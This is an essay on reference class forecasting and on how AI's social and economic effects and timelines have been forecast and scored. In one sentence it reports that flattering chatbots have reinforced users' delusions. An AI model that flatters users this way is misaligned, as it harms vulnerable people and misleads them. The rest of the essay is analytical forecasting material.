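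Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, discuss a well-known puzzle about choosing a reference class. A thousand people attended a rodeo and only ten paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian scout. His chance of having paid is 1 percent as a member of the crowd, 90 percent as a scout and 67 percent as a Canadian. With these totals, Alfred must have paid, because otherwise nine other scouts and two other Canadians did, which makes eleven payers instead of ten. If the total had been eleven, he might or might not have paid, and the choice of reference class would still matter. The choice between printing and electricity as precedents for transformative AI is similarly unresolved.

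### Listing analogies and rating them

A forecaster who can't rank the classes can still use several past cases. Green and Armstrong (2007) describe a procedure for this in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. Experts list past situations that resemble the new one, rate how similar each is, and match each past outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. An administrator, rather than the experts, then derives the forecast from their answers.

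Suppose an expert on labour disputes lists three past strikes and rates their similarity to a new one at 8, 5 and 2 out of 10. The first two ended in compromise and the third in defeat for the union. If the administrator weights the outcomes by similarity, compromise gets 13 points out of 15, or 87 percent.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on decisions made in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance, while experts using structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy reached 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Some of that gain may come from the experts' knowledge rather than the method, since people who can recall several close cases probably know the subject better. Letting experts collaborate did not improve accuracy.

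*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) found a smaller benefit from structured analogies, which improved accuracy by 8.4 percent on average over unaided judgement when people forecast the impact of events such as conflicts and epidemics. The two studies measured different things, but the later result is a reason not to expect gains as large as those in the first.

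Marketing researchers use analogies for a question closer to AI, how fast people will buy a new kind of product. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2011), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, examined this with the Bass model, a standard description of how products spread. In this model, the rate at which people who have not yet bought the product do so is:

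p + q × share who have already bought

Here p represents people who buy on their own initiative, and q represents the influence of earlier buyers. Forecasters can't estimate either number from sales figures before a product goes on sale, so they borrow them from an earlier product. The choice of product can change the forecast considerably. If q is 0.4, sales peak after about nine years when p is 0.01, but after about six when p is 0.03. For AI, such a model would forecast when people start using it, but not when they reorganise their work.

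### Letting similar cases count for more

Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting an Origin Story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), asked whether the reference class for a director's next film is his own films or similar films. Executives may not use a reference class at all. One studio head said in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* that he typically forecast a new film's revenue from a single earlier film, and had never used more than two.

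Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, proposed **similarity-based forecasting**, which keeps a large class but gives the closest cases more influence. In its simplest form:

forecast = sum of (similarity × outcome) / sum of similarities

Lovallo and colleagues weight each past case by its similarity to the new one. If three earlier films took $100 million, $40 million and $20 million, and their similarity weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the forecast is $74 million, compared with $53 million from a plain average. In a test on film revenues, they found that this method forecast better than regression models, which apply one fitted formula to every film.

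Their other test concerned private equity, in which investors buy whole companies, and they found that a class of analogies did better than a few familiar ones. McKinsey Quarterly describes an exercise of this kind. A group first forecast the return on a current investment by working through the steps it would take, and their median answer was about 50 percent. They then compared the investment with categories of similar ones, and their forecast was more than double the return on the closest matches. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* reports a smaller gap in its account of Lovallo's research. Investors expected their own deals to return 50 percent more than similar outside deals, and cut their forecasts sharply once they noticed. Both accounts compare forecasts with other deals, which is good evidence of optimism but doesn't show what the investors' own deals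 eventually earned.

McKinsey Quarterly cites research in which using the correct reference class cut estimation errors by 70 percent, but forecasters get that benefit only if they know which class is correct.

Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, object that both structured analogies and Lovallo's tests rely on people to choose similar cases, which favours whatever comes easily to mind. They use data to select the cases instead. To forecast a company's sales growth, they pick one characteristic, such as its profit margin, find the past companies closest on it, and use the whole spread of growth rates those companies went on to have. If the spreads are right, a tenth of companies should have actual growth in the lowest tenth of their own forecast spread, another tenth in the next, and so on.

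They ran this check on 21,808 American firms between 1950 and 2019, comparing different characteristics, and found that past operating margins were particularly good for choosing the reference class. A forecaster told only to choose "similar" firms would not have known this, and finding it out took about 300,000 observations. Only 48 percent of firms were still in the dataset ten years later, so the long-range classes contain only survivors, as does the list of famous inventions.

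*Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) extends the method to several characteristics, but each added characteristic can quickly reduce the number of cases. If each one excludes nine firms in ten, 20,000 firms shrink to 2,000 after the first and to 20 after the third. A forecaster who starts with three technologies would run out of cases almost immediately.

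### Averaging the classes, then adjusting

Luke Muehlhauser's essay *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several outside views, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result with an inside view. In his example of choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food together favor a Thai restaurant. Then somebody gives him a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. He changes his forecast of how much he will enjoy dinner because none of the reference classes reflect the fruit's effect.

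The last step is the risky one, because a forecaster can use it to restore whatever answer they began with. The essay's example of a good inside view shows how hard it is to know when an adjustment is justified. Processors had been getting faster for decades, and some people reasoned from physics that the trend would end around 2005. It broke down in 2004. In the comments, a researcher who later checked the chip industry's reports says he found warnings of obstacles at about the right time, but nobody who had definitely predicted the slowdown. The industry's speed projections, which were officially targets, stayed far too high for years afterwards.

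Weights also need some basis. A simple method is to score each class out of ten, considering both how closely it resembles the new case and how many members it has, and then average the classes' base rates using the scores. A more careful version treats each base rate as a noisy measurement:

weight = 1 / [(likely error from dissimilarity)² + rate × (1 − rate) / (number of cases − 1)]

In this example with invented figures, a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that hospitals will adopt a new way of checking scans within ten years. Ten of 40 past changes to hospital software took hold that quickly, and so did three of five past changes to who may make a diagnosis. The forecaster thinks the rate for the software class is likely to be off by 20 percentage points, and the rate for the diagnosis class, which is a closer match, by ten. Weighting by similarity alone would give the diagnosis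 class four times the weight of the software class and produce a forecast of 53 percent. But the diagnosis class has only five members, and once the formula accounts for that, the software class gets more weight and the forecast falls to 39 percent.

The formula is undefined for a class with one member, because the last term becomes zero divided by zero. If a forecaster treats printing as its own class, its weight therefore depends entirely on the forecaster's opinion of how similar printing is to AI.

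### Fitting many classes at once

Insurers and hospitals have enough records to use hundreds of overlapping classes. Roth and Tolbert call predictions consistent with a class if the average prediction for its members is within a small margin of the outcome's frequency among them. **Multicalibration** requires predictions to be consistent with every class on a list.

A hospital might use a model to predict which patients will return within 12 weeks. If the model gives people over 70 an average risk of 20 percent but 30 percent of them return, the hospital raises those predictions by ten percentage points. It then checks diabetics and people who live alone, and rechecks the over-70s if a later correction has made their average wrong again. Each correction reduces the model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end. The hospital doesn't need to decide whether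 a patient is mainly a diabetic or mainly someone over 70.

Two models could pass every check and still disagree about many patients. The hospital can then form a new class from the patients to whom the first model gives a clearly higher risk. Suppose the first model's predictions for them average 40 percent and the second's average 20 percent. The share who return can't match both, so at least one model is wrong and the hospital can correct it. In Roth and Tolbert's example, it takes around 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 records to bring two fairly accurate models within five percentage points of each other for 95 percent of patients.

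*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because a forecaster can choose a method that is calibrated on the sets of interest. This answer is reasonable for the hospital, which can check its predictions every 12 weeks.

Historical data on technology are far scarcer. The 25 technologies and 139 countries in Comin and Mestieri's study make at most 3,475 pairs, a tenth of what the hospital needs. The pairs aren't independent either, because a technology that reached Belgium late probably reached France late too. They also record only when a technology arrived, and economists have just a handful of cases showing how long a society took to reorganise around one. In a class with one member, an outcome has happened either always or never, so predictions that fit every such class would only repeat what happened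 before.

Multicalibration could help with smaller questions about AI. A statistical agency might predict which of 50,000 firms will move from testing AI to using it regularly within a year, check its predictions by industry, size and region, and correct them annually. The agency would learn a good deal about diffusion, but it would still have only one AI revolution to learn from.

### An illustrative forecast from three lags

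For adaptation as a whole, then, forecasters have to choose weights by judgement. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster uses lags of 150 years for print, 40 for electricity and 15 for the internet, with similarity weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The weighted arithmetic mean is:

0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 15 = 49.5 years

The weighted geometric mean is much shorter:

150^0.2 × 40^0.3 × 15^0.5 ≈ 32 years

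With the arithmetic mean, an error of ten years counts the same whether the lag is 15 years or 150. The geometric mean gives equal weight to doubling the lag and halving it, which makes more sense when the precedents differ tenfold. A forecaster could also average speeds, counting 1/150 of the change each year for print, 1/40 for electricity and 1/15 for the internet. With the same lags and weights, this gives 24 years, half the first answer.

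| Weights for print, electricity and internet | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 49.5 years | 32 years |
| One third each | 68 years | 45 years |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 36 years | 25 years |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 46 years | 38 years |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 76.5 years | 51 years |

Print has a fifth of the weight in the first row but accounts for 30 of the 49.5 years in the arithmetic mean. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the internet to print adds 13.5 years to this mean, while moving it to electricity adds only 2.5. Anyone who uses this mean should focus mainly on whether print belongs in the list.

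A mean also discards the disagreement between the precedents. The forecaster could instead keep all three, with a 50 percent chance that AI follows the internet, 30 percent that it follows electricity and 20 percent that it follows print. No precedent will repeat itself exactly, so suppose there are about two chances in three that AI's lag falls within a factor of two of whichever one it follows. (The calculation uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.) The combined forecast is then:

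| Lag | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 15% |
| 10 to 30 years | 38% |
| 30 to 100 years | 30% |
| Over 100 years | 17% |

This is far more useful to someone planning a pension system or a medical school than "about 32 years".

Weighting precedents by probability assumes that one of them is the right guide and the forecaster doesn't know which. Standard Bayesian model averaging in machine learning likewise assumes that exactly one model is correct. A reader's comment on Muehlhauser's essay cites research by Monteith and colleagues showing that this method often did worse than cruder ones, and that allowing for a mixture of models to be correct fixed the problem. AI could well follow a mixture of precedents too, reaching people as the internet did while firms reorganise as slowly as they did around electric motors. In that case, a blended lag is easier to defend than one taken from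 a single precedent, but forecasting the two processes separately would be better still.

The forecaster may also want a class for "no precedent fits". If it gets a weight of 0.2 and the other weights shrink in proportion, the mean lag can't be calculated, because the new class has no lag data. If the forecaster assumes a lag for it, the arithmetic mean is about 41 years with a lag of five years, and about 100 with a lag of 300. The probability of a lag under 30 years can still be bounded without that assumption. It was 52 percent before the new class was added and is now between 42 and 62 percent, depending on how likely such a lag is if no precedent fits. The forecaster can report that range, as Kyburg would, or narrow it with an inside view.

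Some allowance of this kind is reasonable even for someone who thinks AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology. If AI and the three precedents were four random draws from one class, AI would have a one-in-four chance of having the shortest lag and the same chance of having the longest. Its lag would therefore have a 50% chance of falling outside the precedents' range of 15 to 150 years.

### Related precedents and convenient weights

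Precedents that resemble each other can distort an average. Suppose the forecaster adds the PC, the smartphone and cloud computing to the list, gives each a lag of 15 years, and weights all six technologies equally. The arithmetic mean falls from 68 years to 42, but the additions contain little new information, because all four digital technologies spread through many of the same firms, over the same networks and in the same few decades. If four precedents are equally reliable and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, averaging them provides only as much information as averaging 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.75), or about 1.2, independent precedents.

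A forecaster can treat the digital technologies as one family, give the family a single weight, and divide that weight among its members. This is simpler than calculating weights from these correlations, and three technologies are too few to estimate them. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 works and found that averaging several forecasts nearly always improves accuracy, but that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly. In a competition covering 1,001 economic series, a simple average did better than the more complex combination. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports the same pattern. The usual explanation is that estimating the weights introduces errors.

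Equal weights aren't neutral here, even though simple averages have worked well in economics. Economists usually average forecasts of the same quantity that lie fairly close together, whereas these lags range from 15 to 150 years, so the result depends heavily on which precedents are included. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two sets of weights must differ surprisingly widely before their accuracy differs by a meaningful amount, because variation in the underlying forecasts outweighs the effect of the weights. There will be only one outcome for AI, so forecasters won't be able to tell from it whose weights were better.

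Forecasters have a lot of room to choose weights and averaging methods that give the answer they already expect. One who expects 25 years can choose weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and a geometric mean, while one who expects 75 can choose 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and an arithmetic mean. Neither choice looks unreasonable, and neither forecaster need be dishonest, since forecasters know roughly how long each technology took before they rate its similarity to AI.

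The best protection is to write down the list of classes, the start and end events, the weights and the type of average before calculating anything. Forecasters should use a written definition to select technologies, so that the list includes some that few people remember. Green and Armstrong's division of labour also helps, and forecasters could extend it by asking people to rate unnamed technologies from a description of who had to retrain, what they had to build and who could refuse. The forecaster can then publish the result with each class left out in turn. In the example, the arithmetic mean is 24 years without print, 54 without electricity and 84 without the internet.

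A forecaster who fixes the list of reference classes in advance may leave out one that nobody considered in 2026 but that seems obvious by 2030. The forecaster can add it then, provided that the original forecast stays on the record beside the new one.

### From films and conflicts to rare technologies

The tests of these methods come from fields with many cases and quick outcomes. Studios learn within weeks whether a film has succeeded, and planners of roads and railways can compare many completed projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that the American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting in 2005. A similar test on technological revolutions would take centuries. The conflict experiments also gave experts a short list of possible decisions, whereas nobody can list all the ways a society might reorganise around AI.

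A forecaster who uses structured analogies for AI therefore has no grounds to expect 14 percentage points more accuracy. But the findings that people rely on one or two familiar cases and think their own case is better than the others probably still apply, because they concern the forecaster more than the subject.

Telling a forecaster to consider several reference classes may achieve very little by itself. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four language models, using 100 forecasting questions. The models' average squared error was between 0.21 and 0.23. A prompt to use multiple reference classes reduced this error by 0.004, which was indistinguishable from no effect. Prompts about base rates did slightly better, but not significantly, and asking for Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts clearly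 worse. The models were from 2024 and much weaker than current ones, and the questions resolved within weeks.

A more promising approach is to break a new case into familiar parts. Research described in strategy+business' *Looking Outside A Fresh Approach to Project Management* acknowledges that precedents are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies, but McKinsey Quarterly argues that a reference class exists even for groundbreaking ones. Its example is the music company EMI, which developed the CT scanner in the 1970s. EMI took about five years to release its first machine, and rivals with established sales networks overtook it. Although the scanner was new, other companies had already entered markets where they had no sales network. The example benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in 1970 would have had to choose that class over "companies with a revolutionary product".

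For AI, a forecaster could ask how long hospitals have taken to change who signs off scans, or how long legislatures have taken to revise liability rules. Such classes have dozens of cases, which can be collected quickly. Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, assembled 53 past counterinsurgency campaigns in just over 36 hours to inform American strategy in Iraq. These narrower classes remain useful as long as AI doesn't eliminate the steps they measure. If hospitals stop requiring anyone to sign off scans, data on how long they took to change the signatory will be of little use to a forecaster.

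## How forecasters have weighed precedents for AI, and how they have scored

Few people who forecast AI have written down which past cases they used and how much weight they gave each one. Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy did so in 2021, although he was forecasting when somebody would build human-level AI, not how societies would adapt to it. Respondents to later surveys have predicted which past technology AI will match, and what it will do to growth and jobs. The dates for some of these forecasts, and for many others about AI, have now passed.

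### A rule of succession for human-level AI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Each year this person heard only how much effort researchers had put in and whether they had succeeded. Success meant programs that could do virtually any mental task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked what chance this person, in 2021, should give to success by the end of 2036.

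Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives something that has failed to happen in n trials a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. After 64 years without success, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 66, and the chance over the 16 years to 2036 is about 20 percent. But the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and 91 percent within ten, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

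Davidson kept the structure of the rule and replaced its starting point:

chance of success in the next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success in the first year, n is the number of failed years so far, and v measures how firmly the forecaster holds the starting figure. When v is large, failures change the forecast slowly. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

Suppose N is 300 and v is 1. After 64 failures, the chance of success in 2021 is 1 in 364, so the chance of another failure is 363/364. For 2022 it is 364/365, and so on. The product of the 16 fractions through 2036 simplifies to 363/379, so the chance of success by 2036 is 4.2 percent.

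The figure of 300 came from four reference classes.

| Reference class | Suggested first-year chance | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000; cautiously 1 in 300; optimistically 1 in 50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
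| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

He had the best data on mathematical conjectures, but he thought that class was the least like AI. The class he trusted most had 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years and were drawn from fields that had succeeded. The class of transforming technologies had at most two past events. He found no useful formula for combining the four classes, so he used his judgement to choose a probability range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which gives a 1.5 to 9 percent chance by 2036.

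He then changed what counted as a trial. Counting years treats 2020 like 1960, although far more people were working on AI in 2020. If a trial is instead a 1 percent rise in the total years of work that researchers have done, the central estimate becomes 8 percent. If it is a 1 percent rise in the computing power behind the largest system, the estimate becomes 15 percent. Davidson gave each version a weight of 30 percent and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that human-level AI is impossible:

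0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% ≈ 8%

The full calculation also adjusts the weights for the failures so far, but it gives the same result. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 percent.

The start date can double or triple a historical lag, but it hardly matters here, because a forecaster who expected a long wait learns little from a few more failures. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, counting from 1650, when philosophers were trying to turn reasoning into symbols, lowers the calendar-year estimate from 4.2 to 2.3 percent, while counting from 2000 raises it to 4.8 percent.

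Davidson raised most of the objections himself, including that the chance of success surely varies from year to year and that the method ignores evidence about how close researchers are. He thought ignoring this evidence made the near-term forecasts too high, because the AI of 2021 fell far short of human ability. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) adds that the choice of reference classes is subjective and greatly affects the result.

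Davidson's method is based only on the fact that human-level AI has not arrived, so every further year without it lowers the forecast. Extending the calendar-year version to the end of 2025 reduces the chance of human-level AI by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.9 percent. Yet AI became dramatically more capable over those five years, which is evidence for a higher forecast that the method leaves out. Davidson offered his figures as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, and anyone who has done that should now be far above 8 percent. Nobody can properly score the original forecast before 2036, and even then the arrival of human-level AI would not, on its own, prove that 8 percent was wrong.

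Even a perfect forecast of when human-level AI will be invented would provide almost no information about how societies will adapt to it. The time mathematicians take to prove a conjecture can't be used to estimate how long hospitals take to change who checks a scan. The invention of human-level AI is one possible starting point for measuring the lag before societies adapt, but a forecaster would still need to estimate how long that lag lasts.

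### Which technology will AI match by 2040?

The Forecasting Research Institute asks about precedents directly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. One question uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for those of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for those of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

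The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average probabilities that panellists assigned in April and May 2026. The first row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the published figures from 100%.

| AI's level by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
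| 9 | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts therefore thought AI as likely to surpass electricity by 2040 as to match it. The public expected less.

The panel had answered the same question in the summer of 2025. Among the people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved. These averages should be read with care, because the step from 7 to 8 may not be as big as the step from 8 to 9. The share of experts who thought electricity's level was the most likely grew from 38 to 53 percent. Superforecasters most often chose the level of credit cards in 2025 and that of electricity in 2026. Three quarters of people stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11 percent moved down by more than one level.

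A forecast that AI will match electricity by 2040 is bold because it expects AI to take effect faster than electricity did. The year 2040 is 18 years after ChatGPT's release. In 1900, 18 years after Edison's power station opened, electricity drove less than a twentieth of American factory machinery, and someone ranking it by its effects so far might well have put it at level 7. A panellist who expects AI to have had electricity's full effect by 2040 is using electricity as a guide to how much will change, but not to how long the change will take.

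The panel expects AGI later than this might suggest. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 25 percent chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20 percent chance of agreement by 2039, well below the 35 percent average chance that AI surpasses electricity by 2040. The comparison is rough because it mixes medians and averages, but some panellists evidently expect AI to surpass electricity before it can do everything an expert can.

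In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. They also studied 1.7 million words of panellists' reasons for expecting fast or slow progress, and found that the vast majority of forecasts anticipated far less progress than laboratory leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply. In the panel's next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters thought that AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050.

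The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of one early result. It had asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI's progress, but it reported their answers as the probability of that progress happening. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the objection, the revision, and a full explanation of the error by the blogger titotal.

Suppose a panellist is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. The panellist should then answer 20 percent for "rapid", despite giving rapid progress no chance. Reading such answers as probabilities could also hide a real belief in rapid progress, if someone expected colleagues to be slow to admit it. The AGI question also relies on the panel's opinion, but it avoids this confusion by asking for the chance that a majority will agree, and the institute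 reports it that way. Some reliance on opinion is hard to avoid with questions about precedents, because no instrument measures whether AI has matched electricity.

### Economists and the "rapid" scenario

Any forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of what economic effects that will have. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about the two separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of academic economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Each person assigned probabilities to three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030, then forecast growth and employment under each one.

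In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all five-day jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or days. The scenarios specify what AI can do but not how widely it is adopted. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

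On average, economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61 percent. Yet the median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 1.7 percent in official and private long-run forecasts. The economists relied mostly on outside views, citing historical base rates, slow adoption and the usual effects of general-purpose technologies. They also cited an ageing population and possible shortages of infrastructure.

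They kept to those precedents even when the survey told them to assume rapid progress. Their growth forecast rose only to 3.5 percent a year, which would double the economy in 20 years instead of 28. They expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth. Experts as a whole attributed about half of the fall in the workforce, or some ten million jobs, to AI. America had growth this fast after the Second World War, a share of adults in the workforce this low before most women took paid jobs, and inequality this high in the early twentieth century. Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios and Hanson's next mode of growth are far more extreme.

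The economists' policy views fit the same precedents. About 72 percent supported retraining for workers affected by AI, and 37 percent supported a universal basic income. Retraining makes sense if displaced workers will have other jobs to move to, as the weavers' grandchildren did.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they held different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, which is the survey's most useful result for choosing precedents. Some economists have argued instead that people differ about AI's effects mainly because they expect different rates of technical progress.

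A survey can separate disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is from disagreement about how it would affect growth. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2 percent without rapid progress and 4 percent with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 30 percent. Their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 2.6 percent. Now suppose both give it a 20 percent chance, but one expects growth of 2.5 percent in that case and the other 8 percent. Their overall forecasts are then 2.1 and 3.2 percent, nearly three times as far apart. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement about the effect on growth than about the likelihood of rapid progress.

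But the scenarios specify AI's abilities only in 2030, and the long-run forecasts extend to 2050. Two people who accept the same rapid scenario may still imagine very different AI in 2045, and the resulting difference in their forecasts would appear in the survey as disagreement about AI's effects. The share of disagreement that comes from different expectations of technical progress is therefore probably larger than the survey indicates, though it's hard to say how much larger.

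### Forecasts of abilities and revenue

Forecasters have a much longer record of predicting AI's abilities than its effects, and recently most of them have underestimated how fast those abilities would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

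| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
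| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

In the last and worst miss, the median forecast from that survey of more than a thousand researchers was off by 28 years. Todd had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, by the end of 2027. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

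One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent. For simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. Only the forecast for a cybersecurity test missed by as much as 20 points. All three forecasts still underestimated progress.

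Todd attributes his own misses largely to hedging. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which continued. If other forecasters hedged in the same way, the table contains far fewer than six independent mistakes, because one wrong guess about the trend would cause errors in mathematics, software and revenue together. This is also a reason not to conclude that superforecasters are bad at this in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, which they had answered in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall.

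The AI Futures Project has one of the better records, though the speed of progress recently surprised its forecasters too. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. They thought that year the most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he scored.

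In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's share of this acceleration would by itself make progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4 percent.

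They all now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The group has been open about its failed forecast, which is a good reason to take it seriously, but the revision was large enough to justify widening its ranges. Several methods behind the new dates agree partly because they extend the same short run of data, much of it from one company. None of the methods uses printing, electricity or farming as a precedent.

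*AI 2027* makes one claim about precedents, that superhuman AI's impact over the next decade will exceed the Industrial Revolution's. Revenue and benchmark scores can't confirm or refute this claim, and the decade doesn't end until 2035.

Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier record suggests that forecasts about AI technology can turn out better than forecasts about its effects on society. *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, anticipated the rise of chatbots, models that reason in steps, training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. But he also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories. People increasingly choose platforms that suit their politics, but the left and right in most democracies still share the same search engines, video sites and chatbots.

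Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many people predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which in their view has not happened, while few foresaw that people would treat chatbots as companions or that flattering chatbots would reinforce users' delusions. They argue that such effects depend on how people and technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. One scenario and a few examples are thin evidence for a general rule, but they fit the history of print, whose first users expected more books but not the Reformation.

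### Two predictions about the limits of AI

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people already perform many tasks about as well as possible, because chance limits what anyone can achieve. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

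The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each, and they could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

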